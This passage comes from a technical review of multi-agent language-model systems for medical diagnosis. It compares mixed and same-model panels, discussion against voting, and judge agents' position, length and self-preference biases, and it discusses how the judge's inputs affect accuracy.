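In the rare-disease cases, Yuan and colleagues' mixed panel beat Gemini alone by less than two percentage points on the first diagnosis. Its lead was larger across the top ten diagnoses, which included the right disease 61.35% of the time, compared with 56.41% for Gemini alone. Lists pooled without any discussion show the same pattern.

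In one of their cases, the patient had a small jaw, a cleft palate and gaps in the ribs. OpenAI's o4-mini, working alone, gave isolated Pierre Robin sequence as its top diagnosis, but that explains only the jaw and palate. The mixed panel discussed the case and reached the right diagnosis, cerebrocostomandibular syndrome, which explains all three findings.

Teams made of three copies of one model had uneven results. On a subset of 88 rare-disease cases, Gemini alone ranked the right disease first in 42, and three copies of Gemini did so in 38. The number of cases with the right disease in the top ten fell further, from 62 to 52. Yuan and colleagues think that the identical agents reinforced one another's mistakes and dropped diagnoses that a single copy would have kept.

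On the 165 complex case reports, every such team did better than its model alone:

| Model | Alone | Three copies with a supervisor |
|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | 32.12% | 35.76% |
| Gemini-2.5-Pro | 20.00% | 33.94% |
| Claude-4.5-Sonnet | 19.39% | 32.73% |

The supervisor was o4-mini in all three teams. The Gemini and Claude teams both ended up close to o4-mini's own score, so the supervisor may have contributed much of their large gains when it wrote the final list. The mixed panel scored 36.36%, one case more than the team of three o4-minis.

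Yuan and colleagues checked the supervisor's influence on their smallest subset, of 40 cases. The mixed panel got the first diagnosis right in 16 or 17 cases under each of three supervisors. But the team of o4-mini doctors went from 6 right under an o4-mini supervisor to 13 under Gemini, about the same as the 12 Gemini got alone. The supervisor cannot explain every result, though. A team of three Claude doctors under o4-mini got 14 of the same cases right, while Claude alone got 1 and o4-mini alone got 4.

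The mixed panel also missed some diagnoses that the best single model or same-model team got right. This happened in 7% to 14% of cases on three of the four sets, and Yuan and colleagues call it the "consensus trap". Overall, the mixed panel gained more correct diagnoses than it lost. But the study didn't test pooling the three models' lists without a discussion, so it can't show how much the discussion added beyond using three different models.

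A smaller study has the same gap. In *The Triage and Diagnostic Accuracy of Frontier Large Language Models*, Sorich, Mangoni and colleagues (2024) gave 48 short written cases to GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro. Each model read the other two models' analyses and could update its own once, and then a fourth model identified the majority answer. The team of models got the first diagnosis right in 47 cases, compared with 45 for GPT-4o alone, 46 for Claude and 34 for Gemini.

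The team got one more case right than its best member, and a vote on the original answers might have done as well. On triage, where the models had to decide whether the patient needed urgent care, the team got 44 cases right, while the single models got 44, 45 and 44. The models' most common triage error was overestimating urgency, and discussion is unlikely to correct a tendency that all the members share.

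### Microsoft's panel of one model

Microsoft's MAI-DxO is the most prominent system of this kind. A single model plays all five doctors on its panel, according to DoNews' account of the *Science* paper, *顶刊给“AI医生”正名* (2026). One doctor keeps a ranked list of the three most likely diseases, and another picks up to three tests per round. A third looks for evidence against the leading diagnosis, a fourth watches the costs, and a fifth checks the reasoning for contradictions.

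The five roles divide the work of one diagnosis instead of each producing their own, so there is no majority to outvote a minority. The system therefore only loosely follows the loop of answering, sharing and testing for agreement. The role that argues against the leading diagnosis still addresses the main danger of consensus, which is early agreement on a wrong answer.

DoNews retells a case from the paper in which this seems to have helped. The patient had fallen repeatedly for months and had weak legs, easy bruising, bleeding gums and tooth loss. GPT-5, working alone, focused on nerve disease, ordered several tests and ended with a vague explanation involving many factors. MAI-DxO linked the gum and tooth problems to an earlier stomach bypass and a diet with little fruit, ordered a vitamin C test and diagnosed scurvy.

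Most coverage compares MAI-DxO with doctors. On 304 difficult cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*, the system was right about 83% of the time, and doctors who could look things up were right about 36% of the time. That comparison measures the whole system, including the model, so it doesn't isolate the panel's effect. *Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models* reports an 11-point gain over the same models used alone, which is a fairer test of the panel. In *Microsoft Diagnostic AI Beats Generalists On Hard Cases* (2026), the physician Yusuf Yeşil similarly credits the panel with raising accuracy but thinks that most of the accuracy comes from the underlying models.

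Even the 11 points do not measure the effect of discussion alone, because the panel format also changes which tests the system orders, and therefore what information it has about the patient. The other panels in this section all work from a fixed description. An average can also hide large differences between models, because weaker ones have more room to improve. Isolating the effect of the roles would require comparing the panel with several independent runs of the same model that follow the same procedure for ordering tests.

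### Evidence against discussion

Ji and colleagues came closer to isolating it. They ran four protocols on the same 2,450 MedXpertQA questions, three times each, with DeepSeek-V4-Flash in every role. The protocols were a single answer, a vote of five, the open committee (with one round of revision) and the evidence board (with no discussion). A judge makes the final choice in both the committee and the board.

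| Protocol | Accuracy | Tokens used (single answer = 1) | Gain over the vote, in points (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single answer | 39.88% | 1.00 | – |
| Vote of five | 41.06% | 4.96 | – |
| Open committee | 42.20% | 10.73 | 1.14 (0.42 to 1.90) |
| Evidence board | 41.89% | 6.07 | 0.83 (−0.05 to 1.74) |

The committee's gain over the vote is real but small. For every 100 questions, the committee got about one more right and used as many extra tokens as 577 single answers. Tokens are the pieces of text a model reads and writes, and they determine most of the cost. The evidence board was cheaper, but the confidence interval for its gain over the vote includes zero, so it may be no better.

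All the protocols with several answers stayed 13 to 14 points below the oracle ceiling. When the most common first answer was wrong but a minority had the correct one, the open committee still reported the most common answer 73.25% of the time, and the evidence board did so 59.61% of the time.

A vote on the same first answers would have kept the wrong leader every time, so the committee and the board did reject some popular errors, but this did not produce many right answers. The vote missed a right answer in the pool on about 14% of all questions, and the committee dropped the wrong leader in 26.75% of those cases. If it had switched to the right answer each time, it would have gained almost four points over the vote, but it gained only 1.14. The committee must therefore have sometimes switched to another wrong answer or overturned a right leader. The evidence board kept fewer wrong leaders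 than the committee but gained less overall, so it probably made both mistakes more often.

Longer discussion did not consistently improve accuracy. In the separate test of four layouts, Ji and colleagues turned off early stopping and made every panel complete six rounds, which raised token use from about 8 or 9 times that of a single agent to between 33 and 49 times. They also cite earlier work by Choi and colleagues, in which voting accounted for most of the improvement usually credited to debate. Similarly, in their own results, the committee was 2.32 points more accurate than a single answer, and the vote achieved half of that gain with less than half of the tokens.

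### Why the results differ

The Council of AIs and the open committee can both be right, because the effect of a discussion depends on two rates. Let W be the number of disputed cases in which the leading answer is wrong, and R the number in which it is right. If discussion corrects a fraction f of the wrong leaders and spoils a fraction s of the right ones, then

change in right answers = f × W − s × R

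In the Council, discussion corrected 10 of 19 wrong majorities (f = 53%) and turned 2 of 46 right majorities wrong (s = 4%), for a net gain of 8 correct answers. Because there were more right majorities than wrong ones, an s of only 22% would have cancelled the gain.

Discussion helped less on MedXpertQA than on the Council's questions, even though MedXpertQA is much harder. By this formula, a harder exam should favor discussion because more of the leading answers are wrong. The likely reason for the smaller gain is a lower f. The Council rescued 10 of the 16 right answers (63%) that a wrong majority had outvoted, while the open committee can have rescued at most 27%. A model that answers nine questions in ten correctly has learned most of the material, and many of its errors are probably slips that it can recognise when another copy explains the right answer. If it answers only four in ten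 correctly, it is more likely to lack the knowledge needed to tell a sound explanation from a plausible one.

The strength of the model also affects how much discussion helps. Discussion helped GPT-4 a lot on rare diseases but helped the larger Llama model little, and Kaesberg and colleagues suggest that a larger model invents fewer facts for the other agents to catch. If so, the gains measured on models from 2023 and 2024 overstate what discussion would add today. The evidence for a trend is thin, because the exams and protocols changed along with the models.

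Diversity also matters, because agents with the same answers have nothing to discuss. Ji and colleagues ran all five agents in the four-protocol experiment on one model, with prompts that differed in little more than a name. They set the temperature to 0, which removes most of the randomness from the model's output. The vote's small gain over a single answer suggests that the five agents seldom contributed different knowledge. Shaikh and colleagues also used one model, but at temperature 1, which lets the answers vary more. Yuan and colleagues' mixed panel gained the most on the 40-case subset, where the three models overlapped least in the cases they got right. The four-protocol experiment is therefore a fair test of discussion among near-identical agents, but its results are a poor guide to how panels of different models would perform.

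## Judge agents and when they recognise the right diagnosis

A judge agent made the final choice in both the open committee and the evidence board, and it often chose a popular wrong answer when the right one was available. A judge can choose a correct minority answer over a popular wrong one only if it can recognise the right diagnosis. How well it does this depends on the judge, the case and the model that wrote the candidate diagnoses.

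### What a judge reads and what it returns

The simplest judge picks one candidate. In *Peacemaker or Troublemaker* (2025), a study of debates between two agents, the judge reads the question and both responses and must choose one agent. It returns that agent's name and answer letter, a brief explanation, and a confidence rating of high, medium or low.

A ranking judge orders all the candidates from best to worst. Ji and colleagues tested one that reads the question, the answer options and eight anonymous rationales in shuffled order. Its ranking is valid only if every rationale appears exactly once. The system can then report the top candidate's answer or use the ranks as voting weights.

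Some judges can also write a new answer. Ribeiro, Garrido and colleagues (2026), in *BIT.UA at BioASQ 14B*, built one for a biomedical question-answering competition. Their judge reads the question, the candidate answers and the documents the system retrieved. It scores each answer from 0 to 1 for correctness, support in the documents, completeness and overall quality, then picks the best or combines several. It also reads reference answers when they exist, but a judge in a clinic would never have them.

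In other systems, the judge rules after a discussion. In *Improving Clinical Diagnosis with Counterfactual Multi-Agent Reasoning* (You, Chen and colleagues, 2026), specialist agents discuss a case until they agree or run out of rounds. A judge then settles any remaining disagreement and writes out the reasoning. With a small Llama model, 23% to 36% of cases ended without agreement, depending on the test set. In one case, a man's lungs had filled with fluid after brain surgery, and the pulmonologist agent first diagnosed acute respiratory distress syndrome. It later switched to neurogenic pulmonary edema, in which the brain injury itself causes the fluid. The panel remained split, and the judge chose the second diagnosis because it explained the lung findings more completely.

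A debate is a more formal version, in which agents argue for and against a diagnosis. In *Thinking Like a Clinician* (2026), an "angel" agent collects evidence for a diagnosis, a "devil" agent looks for evidence against it, and the judge keeps, modifies or discards the diagnosis. The mediator in *Dialectic-Med* (2026) returns the winner of the exchange, the current best diagnosis, a confidence score and a decision on whether to continue. *BLUEmed* (2026), a system for finding errors in clinical notes, withholds the note from its judge, which reads only the experts' arguments and the retrieved medical evidence. This keeps the judge from forming its own impression of the note, but the judge also misses any finding that neither expert mentions.

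### Order, length and self-preference

Judges can prefer an answer for reasons unrelated to whether it is right. Position bias, for example, is a preference for an answer because of its place in the list. Lukassen, Weisser and Silbersdorff (2026), in *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?*, measured it by asking judges to choose between two answers, then asking again with the answers swapped. They also sent the original prompts twice so they could subtract changes due to chance. Two judges from 2024 changed 37 and 21 verdicts per 100 beyond chance, while five models from 2026 changed at most six.

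Other recent measurements are less reassuring. *LLMAdBench* (2026) had eight judges compare chatbot responses that contained advertising, and 31.40% of their verdicts were inconsistent when the order of the responses was swapped. *Reliability without Validity* (2026) tested 21 judges. Gemini 2.5 Pro chose each position almost exactly half of the time, while the small model Qwen 3 8B was 19 percentage points away from an even split. *BayesJudge* (2026) found almost no position bias in DeepSeek-V4-Flash but a strong preference for the second answer in Claude Haiku 4.5.

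The type of comparison probably explains part of this disagreement, because order matters most when a judge is unsure. Lukassen and colleagues also tested models that return a probability for each answer instead of text. In most of their tests, irrelevant cues such as order reversed 30% of the verdicts that these models gave with less than 60% confidence, but only 3% of those above 90%. A judge is likely to be unsure when choosing between two plausible diagnoses for the same patient. Asking in both orders and averaging the results cancels the effect of position but doubles the number of queries.

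Newer judges respond differently to filler and to useful detail, which makes length bias harder to describe. Lukassen and colleagues found that all five of their 2026 judges penalised a good answer for padding, whereas GPT-3.5 Turbo rewarded it. *Judging the Judges* (2026) tested slightly older models and found that Llama 3.3 70B and two Gemini models preferred padded answers, while Claude Sonnet 4 preferred shorter ones. But when the shorter answer had lost real content, all the judges chose the complete version at least 88% of the time.

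In medicine, longer answers still seem to have an advantage. Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues (2026), in *The Judge Is Not Impartial*, had eight current models answer 620 questions from practising physicians, then had each model rank all eight answers with authorship hidden. An answer twice as long ranked 1.31 places higher on average, after adjusting for the model that wrote it. Some of that may be deserved, since a longer answer can cover more. But in a diagnostic panel, a model can write a long rationale for a wrong diagnosis as easily as for a right one.

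The main subject of that study was self-preference, a judge's tendency to favor its own output. A judge that ranks its own answer first may simply have written the best one, a problem that *Who Judges Matters* (2026) traces through earlier research. Ansari and colleagues therefore compared how different judges ranked the same answer:

self-preference = average rank from the other judges − rank from the answer's own model

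If the other seven judges rank an answer fifth on average and its own model ranks it third, the self-preference score is +2. All eight models had a positive score, with an average of +1.22 places. GPT-5.6 Sol had the largest, at +2.94. The other judges placed its answers at about 4.7 on average, and it placed them at about 1.7. Claude Opus 5 ranked its own answers above 99.4% of their competitors, but the other judges also ranked them highest, so its score was only +0.97.

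Hiding the names of the models that wrote the answers did not reduce self-preference, which was slightly weaker, by about 0.09 places, when the judges could see the names. Removing the scoring criteria made no clear difference. Ansari and colleagues suspect that the judges respond to familiar style, formatting or patterns of reasoning. Another possible explanation is that a model reaches the same medical conclusion when it judges as when it answers.

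These results do not show how often self-preference leads to a wrong choice. The physicians' review of the answers was incomplete, so it is unclear which rankings were right. *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* (2026) proposes a stricter test of whether a judge prefers its own wrong answer more often than an equally poor answer from another model. Without that comparison, a judge guessing on hard questions can look biased toward itself.

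### When the judge is also one of the specialists

If a panel uses several models and the judge runs on one of them, the agent that shares the judge's model in effect gets a second say. Suppose one of the three agents that answered gastroenteritis in the adrenal case runs on the same model as the judge. The judge has probably misread the darkened skin and high potassium in the same way, and it also tends to rank that agent's writing higher. Both effects make it less likely to choose the correct diagnosis given by the other two agents.

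Using another model from the same company as the judge may not reduce favoritism much. In Ansari and colleagues' study, judges ranked the two answers from their own company's models an average of 1.27 places higher than judges from other companies did. But that average includes each judge's ranking of its own answers, so it doesn't measure how strongly a judge favors its company's other model.

If all the specialists and the judge run on one model, self-preference does little to favour one diagnosis over another, because the same model produced them all, but the shared gaps in knowledge remain. Li, Akhtar and colleagues (2026), in *A Scoping Review of LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare and the MedJUDGE Framework*, warn that a judge can approve an error because neither the judge nor the model that wrote the answer recognises it. A judge from a company with no model on the panel avoids the direct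 conflict of interest, but models from different companies also share many errors.

Medical studies rarely test judges for bias. Of the 49 that Li and colleagues reviewed, three tested for position bias, two for self-preference and one for length bias. Most of the 49 used judges as graders, and only nine used them inside a multi-agent system.

### Measuring how well a judge ranks

A judge without these biases can still fail to recognise a correct diagnosis. Rank AUC measures how well it distinguishes correct candidates from wrong ones. It is the chance that the judge ranks a randomly chosen correct candidate above a randomly chosen wrong one from the same pool. A perfect ranking scores 1, a random order scores 0.5 on average, and a ranking with every wrong candidate above every correct one scores 0.

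The adrenal case has two correct candidates and three wrong ones, which makes 2 × 3 = 6 pairs of one correct and one wrong candidate. The table shows two possible rankings.

| Ranking | 1st | 2nd | 3rd | 4th | 5th | Pairs in the right order |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | right | wrong | wrong | right | wrong | 3 + 1 = 4 |
| B | wrong | right | right | wrong | wrong | 2 + 2 = 4 |

Both rankings have a rank AUC of 4/6, or 0.67, but a system that reports the top candidate would be right with ranking A and wrong with ranking B. The accuracy of the final diagnosis therefore depends both on how much useful information the judge supplies, which rank AUC measures, and on how the system uses it.

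### Reliability and the supply of right answers

Ji and colleagues used rank AUC to test when judges are reliable. They had DeepSeek-V4-Flash answer each question at least 16 times, with more attempts on questions where right or wrong answers were scarce. The share of correct answers among these attempts measures how readily the model produces the right one. They then drew pools of eight candidates and had the same model rank the rationales in a separate call. The main analysis covered 15,336 questions and 823,988 pairs of right and wrong candidates.

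On the questions where correct answers were rarest, rank AUC was below 0.5. The judge put wrong candidates above right ones more often than not, so shuffling the list would have worked better. Reliability rose quickly as correct answers became more common. Ji and colleagues fitted this curve:

rank AUC = 0.5 + A × sigmoid(β × [logit(p) − logit(m)])

Here p is the share of correct answers, A is the total rise above chance and β controls how steep the rise is. The logit of p is log(p / (1 − p)), and the sigmoid function maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. When p equals m, the sigmoid is one half, so m is the share of correct answers at which the curve has completed half of its rise. If A were 0.4, for example, rank AUC would be 0.7 at that point.

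The fitted value of m was 14.7%, with a 95% confidence interval from 14.3% to 15.1%. This is the midpoint of a gradual rise, so a judge does not suddenly become trustworthy at 15%. The curve also cannot go below 0.5, so it does not show the worst results at the low end. Using only the first 16 attempts gave 13.6%, so the extra attempts on difficult questions had little influence.

A judge becomes more reliable as correct answers become more common among all the attempts, even when the number of correct candidates it sees is fixed. In a control experiment on 12,184 questions, every pool contained exactly two correct and six wrong candidates. Reliability still rose in the same way, with the halfway point at 12.2%, so seeing more correct candidates cannot be the whole explanation. When a model seldom answers a question correctly, its right and wrong rationales are apparently harder to tell apart.

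The halfway point varies with the questions, so a builder cannot assume the same figure for a diagnostic panel. About three-quarters of the questions came from the general exam MMLU-Pro and only about 15% from the medical exam MedXpertQA. On Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of very difficult academic questions, the halfway point rose to 28.6% for multiple choice and 36.9% for open answers.

Whether the judge's reliability rises with the share of correct answers also depends on the model that generates the candidates. Ji and colleagues kept DeepSeek as the judge and had another model, Mimo v2.5, answer 12,477 matched questions with its internal reasoning on and with it off. The average rank AUC was 0.8493 in both cases. With reasoning on, reliability again rose steeply with the share of correct answers, reaching the halfway point at 19.0%, and the share explained 92.8% of the variation in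 the fitted data. With reasoning off, reliability hardly depended on the share, which explained 2.2% of the variation. Changing the judge made less difference, since the steep rise also appeared when Mimo ranked DeepSeek's candidates.

A likely reason is that the judge could use reasoning even when the generator could not. A question that Mimo usually gets wrong without reasoning may still be easy for DeepSeek with it, so DeepSeek can recognise a rare right answer. Consistent with this, *Variation in Verification* (2025) found that stronger models make errors that are harder for a checker to detect, and that checkers recognise correct answers less reliably on harder problems. Better specialists may therefore need a better judge.

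### Why the hardest cases defeat the judge

A panel needs a judge most when the right diagnosis has few votes. But few votes usually mean that the case is hard for the models, and a judge built on a similar model has the same difficulty. For example, it may lack the information that adrenal failure darkens the skin, and so fail to recognise that a rationale based on this sign is better. The wrong answers may also include fluent arguments for a more familiar disease.

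A judge has more room to help a panel of five when each agent has a 30% chance of naming the right disease than when each has a 10% chance. If the agents are independent and each has a 10% chance, at least one will be right 41% of the time, but three or more will be right less than 1% of the time. That leaves many outnumbered right answers for the judge to find, but in the main experiment 10% was below the halfway point, below which the judge's ranking is weak. At 30%, at least one agent will be right 83% of the time, but three or more will be right only 16% of the time. The judge then has even more outnumbered right answers to find and is much better at recognising them.

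The judge is therefore unreliable at recognising the right diagnosis in the hardest cases, but not in every case where the majority is wrong. Even in the hardest cases, a weak judge may do better than a majority vote that is wrong almost every time. But a builder doesn't know how often the model would answer correctly for a real patient. If two out of five votes are correct, the model might be right 40% of the time on that case, or it might be nearly always wrong and have guessed correctly twice.

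### The rare-disease experiment

An experiment on rare diseases suggests that the procedure leading up to the judge's decision matters too. Almasoud gave 302 cases to four arrangements of GPT-5.1:

- **Single agent:** one agent reads the case and gives one diagnosis.
- **Hierarchy:** a "resident" lists three diagnoses, a "senior resident" cuts the list to two, and an "attending physician" chooses one.
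- **Specialists with a chairman:** a pathologist, an internist and a radiologist analyse the case separately, and a chairman reads the case and their opinions before giving a diagnosis.
- **Debate with a judge:** a proposer names a diagnosis, a critic argues against it, the proposer defends it, and a judge decides.

| Arrangement | Accuracy score | Reasoning recall | Reasoning gap |
|---|---|---|---|
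| Single agent | 48.5% | – | – |
| Hierarchy | 50.0% | 54.0% | 4.0 |
| Specialists with a chairman | 49.8% | 51.3% | 1.5 |
| Debate with a judge | 27.3% | 44.0% | 16.7 |

The reasoning gap is recall minus accuracy. Almasoud introduced it to separate cases in which the agents never name the right disease from cases in which they name it and then reject it. He attributes the large gap in the debate to "artificial doubt". The critic's objections could lead the judge to abandon a correct diagnosis, and even when the critic had found the right disease, the proposer could persuade the judge to keep the wrong one. The damage was greatest in some of the easiest categories. On allergic diseases, the single agent scored 10 out of 10 and the debate scored 4.

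The 21-point drop is too large to dismiss as noise. Most of it must have happened after the first proposal, because the proposer and the single agent have essentially the same task and use the same model. A judge that repeated the proposer's first answer would presumably have scored about 48%.

The small differences may be due to chance. The hierarchy's lead of 1.5 points over the single agent amounts to four or five exact diagnoses among 302. Almasoud reports no confidence intervals, but a score near 50% on that many cases has a 95% margin of error of up to about 5.6 points either way. Using the same cases for every arrangement makes the comparison more precise, but probably not precise enough to show that either the hierarchy or the chairman improved on one agent. The results for individual diseases are even less reliable, because each of the 33 categories has about nine cases and a single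 diagnosis can move a category's score by a full point out of 10.

The reasoning gap can also understate how many right diagnoses the system loses, because only the accuracy score includes partial credit. Suppose the agents name the right disease in five of ten cases, and the final answer is right in three of those five. In four other cases, the final answer is a closely related disease and earns half credit. Recall is 50%, and accuracy is (3 + 4 × 0.5) / 10, also 50%. The gap is zero even though the system lost two right diagnoses.

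Partial credit can therefore only make losses look smaller than they are. In the debate, at most 27.3% of final answers can have been exact, while the name of the right disease appeared in 44.0% of exchanges. So in at least 16.7% of cases, the name came up but the final answer was not an exact match. The judge did not necessarily reject a well-supported diagnosis in all of these cases, because recall also counts passing mentions. Its keyword search can also miss a correct answer given under another name.

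### Forced objection or judging?

The critic in this debate had to find evidence against the proposed diagnosis, however well supported the diagnosis was. If the proposer correctly diagnosed adrenal insufficiency, the critic could not agree. It might point out that weight loss and low sodium have many other causes, which is true but does not explain the high potassium. The judge then had to weigh an objection that the critic raised only because its instructions required one.

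A critic can also be allowed to agree. Lu and colleagues wrote a "devil's advocate" prompt that tells the agent to vote to keep a diagnosis if the evidence is too strong to challenge. It may vote to remove one only if it can give a specific reason from the patient's notes. Almasoud did not test such a critic, so we cannot tell how much of the loss came from the forced objection and how much from the debate format.

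Letting the agents concede can instead make them agree too soon. Chen, Tauscher and colleagues (2026), in *Automated Detection and Classification of Delusion-related Content in Naturalistic Audio Diaries*, had models label signs of delusional beliefs in recordings by people with persecutory thoughts. When two models disagreed, they debated and could concede to a better argument, and then a third model ruled. The debate lowered accuracy on ambiguous recordings because the agents agreed too early. The same judge model could also rule on the two original answers and their reasoning without a debate.

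Debate with a judge has worked better outside medicine. In *Multiple LLM Agents Debate for Equitable Cultural Alignment* (2025), two agents exchanged feedback once and a judge made the final decision. This beat the single-model baselines in 20 of 21 settings. The judge was a capable model, with 79.2% accuracy on its own, so it may have contributed much of the gain.

Almasoud's own results also make it hard to blame judges in general. The attending physician and the chairman act as judges, since both read other agents' answers and make the final choice. They run on the same model as the debate's judge, yet their arrangements scored at least as well as the single agent. Almasoud also describes the chairman as reading the patient's case, but mentions only the exchange between the agents when describing the debate's judge. Even a good judge would have had trouble telling a real contradiction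 from an invented one if it could not check the objections against the case.

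## What the judge is shown: answers, reasoning or summaries

A judge that cannot see the patient's case has to rely on the agents' account of it, which may have been one of the problems in Almasoud's debate. Even if the judge can read the case, the builder has to decide how to present the agents' work. The judge can be given answers alone, answers with full rationales, a summary by another model, or pooled evidence without names or vote counts.

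### What each format keeps and loses

| Format | Who said it | How many agreed | Link to the patient's chart | Doubt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bare answers | Only with labels | Visible, because repeats show | Lost | Lost, unless agents add a confidence rating |
| Full rationales | Only with labels | Visible | Kept if the agent cites findings | Kept if the agent expresses it |
| Summary | Up to the summarising model | Often stated outright | Only the findings that the model keeps | Easily smoothed away |
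| Pooled evidence | Removed | Removed | Findings kept, but not the diagnosis each one supports | Kept only if it is part of the evidence |

A judge shown only the diagnosticians' answers has little to read, but it can see which answer has the majority, as when "chronic gastroenteritis" appears three times in a list of five. It also has no arguments to check, so it has to solve the case itself and then look for its own answer in the list.

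Full rationales let the judge compare each argument with the chart, though small choices in the layout can still mislead it. In Ji and colleagues' open committee, the judge read every response from both rounds, but the responses weren't labeled by round. An agent that kept its answer therefore appeared twice in support of it, and when an agent changed its answer, the judge saw both answers and couldn't tell which came later.

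In the adrenal case, their evidence board might list weight loss, low sodium, darkened skin and high potassium, and the judge would have to work out which disease fits. This hides from the judge that gastroenteritis was the popular answer, but it also removes the arguments that connect the findings to each diagnosis.

The reason for hiding the count is that agreement among similar agents can look like stronger evidence than it is. Sanghvi, Akash and colleagues (2026) built *MeDxAgent*, a system that questions a simulated patient until it is confident of a diagnosis. When they added ten physician agents and a selector to a simpler version of the system, accuracy fell from 52.8% to 51.1%. They found that repeated predictions from the physician agents inflated the system's confidence, so it stopped asking questions too early.

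A doctor who uses the system needs different information from the judge. Zhu and colleagues recommend that clinicians see the vote distribution, the dissenting rationales and any unresolved contradictions before they rely on a panel's answer. A builder can hide the vote distribution from the judge and still show it to the doctor.

### How much the reasons add

Ji and colleagues tested the value of rationales directly. They used 713 pools of eight candidates in which right answers were present but outnumbered. DeepSeek, acting as the judge, ranked the candidates in each pool under five conditions that differed only in the text it could read. Rank AUC is again the chance that the judge places a right candidate above a wrong one.

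| What the judge read | Rank AUC |
|---|---|
| Answers with their rationales | 0.684 |
| Rationales only | 0.655 |
| Answers only | 0.654 |
| Answers swapped among the candidates | 0.568 |
| Rationales swapped among the candidates | 0.482 |

Adding rationales to the answers raised rank AUC by 0.03, so the judge put about three more pairs in the right order out of every 100. The judge already had most of its advantage over chance when it saw only the answers, presumably because it was working out the questions itself.

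Swapping rationales between candidates hurt the judge's ranking far more than leaving them out. The judge still saw the right answers, but they were paired with other candidates' arguments, and its ranking was no better than a random order. It did better by 0.173 (95% confidence interval 0.139 to 0.208) when rationales stayed with their own candidates than when they were swapped.

When the researchers swapped the answers instead, candidates that had been right kept their own reasoning but displayed another candidate's answer. The researchers still counted these candidates as right, and the judge still ranked them somewhat above the others. This suggests that the judge gives more weight to the argument than to the answer when the two conflict. If so, a summary that attaches a good argument to the wrong diagnosis could be worse than no summary.

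These questions came from GPQA and Humanity's Last Exam, not from a medical exam, and the researchers deliberately included some on which right answers were very rare. Swapping made no clear difference on those, probably because the judge had little useful information to lose. Rationales may be more useful in diagnosis, where they can point to a finding in the chart that the judge overlooked.

Showing full reasoning also made little difference in a similar experiment on discussion among agents. In *Not All Flips Are Conformity* (2026), five agents answered 4,900 general exam questions. When they disagreed, they could revise their answers after reading either the others' answers alone or their full reasoning. A final vote was right 77.18% of the time with answers alone and 77.35% with full reasoning, which used 55% more tokens. The vote was also right 77.35% of the time when each agent reconsidered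 by itself.

### How a facilitator condenses a dispute

A summary adds another model call between the agents and whoever reads their work. In the Council of AIs, for example, a facilitator summarises a dispute and asks a question about it. The agents read this text, but a builder could give a judge the same kind of summary.

Shaikh and colleagues published one of these summaries in full. The exam question is how three nerve signals change when a healthy woman moves from standing to lying down. The signals come from pressure sensors in the neck arteries (baroreceptors), stretch sensors in the heart, and the vagus nerve, which slows the heart. Three agents answered that all three increase. The other two agreed about the heart sensors and the vagus nerve, but one answered that baroreceptor activity would fall and the other that it might fall or stay the same.

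The facilitator's summary begins by naming the three agents that agree, which reveals the three-to-two split before the reader has seen the minority's argument. It then narrows the dispute to the baroreceptors, which spares readers from rereading the points on which all five agree. But it also merges the two minority views, one firm and one tentative, into a single prediction of "a decrease or stability", although only one of the agents had considered stability.

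The closing question, which also frames the dispute, is whether the body's success in maintaining blood pressure could reduce the need for baroreceptor activity, or whether higher pressure would stimulate the sensors regardless. The idea of "need" comes from the minority and is misleading, because baroreceptors respond to pressure. The majority was right that baroreceptor activity increases, because lying down raises the pressure in the neck arteries. A more neutral question would have been what happens to the pressure at the sensors.

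The Council as a whole still gained from its discussions, so a summary can still be useful even with a visible vote count and an imperfect question. But the study didn't compare the facilitator's summaries with the agents' full responses, so it's unclear whether the summaries helped or hindered the Council.

Summaries can also hide a disagreement altogether. In one case from Zhu and colleagues' audit, three specialist agents chose the same option but relied on incompatible rules for staging cancer in the lymph nodes. The agent that combined their views described the conflict as a difference in terminology, so anyone who read only its account would have thought the specialists agreed.

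### Two summaries of the adrenal case

Leaving out one finding can change the apparent strength of each side. Suppose a facilitator writes this about the adrenal case:

> Three agents favor chronic gastroenteritis because of the weight loss and low sodium. Two favor primary adrenal insufficiency because it also explains the darkened skin and high potassium. Which diagnosis accounts for the high potassium?

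It could also write this:

> Three agents favor chronic gastroenteritis and two favor primary adrenal insufficiency. All five agree that the diagnosis must explain the weight loss and low sodium. Is there enough evidence of a hormonal disorder to set aside the more common cause?

Both summaries are accurate, and both reveal the vote. But the one without the potassium result mentions only findings that either disease could explain, and its question puts the burden of proof on the minority. A judge that reads it has little reason to choose adrenal insufficiency. If the judge also has the chart, it can still notice the potassium result, though the question directs its attention elsewhere. A judge with only the summary can't see the finding that best separates the two diseases.

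A fixed format makes such omissions less likely. *MDTeamGPT* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2025) uses a "lead physician" agent to sort the specialists' statements under four headings: points of agreement, conflicts, points that only one specialist raised, and an overall synthesis. The third heading gives a lone finding a place in the summary, but the lead physician still decides what to put there. A builder who wants to be sure that abnormal test results reach the judge should therefore copy them directly from the chart.

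### Tests of full reasoning against summaries

Nobody appears to have published a controlled test in which a judge chooses between diagnoses after reading either full rationales or summaries of them. The closest medical experiments varied what the diagnosing agents read rather than what the judge read.

In *MDTeamGPT*, specialists discussed questions from MedQA and PubMedQA, a set of questions about research abstracts. Average accuracy was 76.3% with ordinary discussion. It barely changed when the lead physician's summaries replaced the raw statements (76.8%) or when the specialists saw only the last two rounds of raw statements (75.9%). Combining summaries with the two-round limit raised it to 81.0%. The experiment used GPT-4 Turbo, and a newer model may cope better with a long discussion.

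Sanghvi and colleagues tested summaries of the patient interview on 4,421 cases. The diagnosing agent was 52.8% accurate when it read the raw dialogue, 54.9% when it read a summary paragraph and 54.6% when it read a structured form. Removing the summariser from their full system lowered accuracy from 57.4% to 54.4%, the largest drop from removing any one agent. They suggest that a clinical summary is more like the case reports in a model's training data than a conversation is. But an interview contains repetition and many replies of "I don't know", so condensing it probably helps more than condensing a specialist's argument would.

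Outside diagnosis, Lee, Yen and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Aggregation for Parallel Scaling of Long-Horizon Agentic Tasks*, compared three inputs for a model that combines eight attempts at a task. The model read only the final answers, read summaries of the attempts, or used search tools to look up passages in the full records. The table shows two of their six tests. HealthBench-Hard asks for long answers to difficult health questions and scores them against a list of criteria, while Humanity's Last Exam asks for short answers.

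| Test and model | Final answers | Summaries | Search of full records |
|---|---|---|---|
| HealthBench-Hard, GLM-4.7-Flash | 15.72 | 7.35 | 27.99 |
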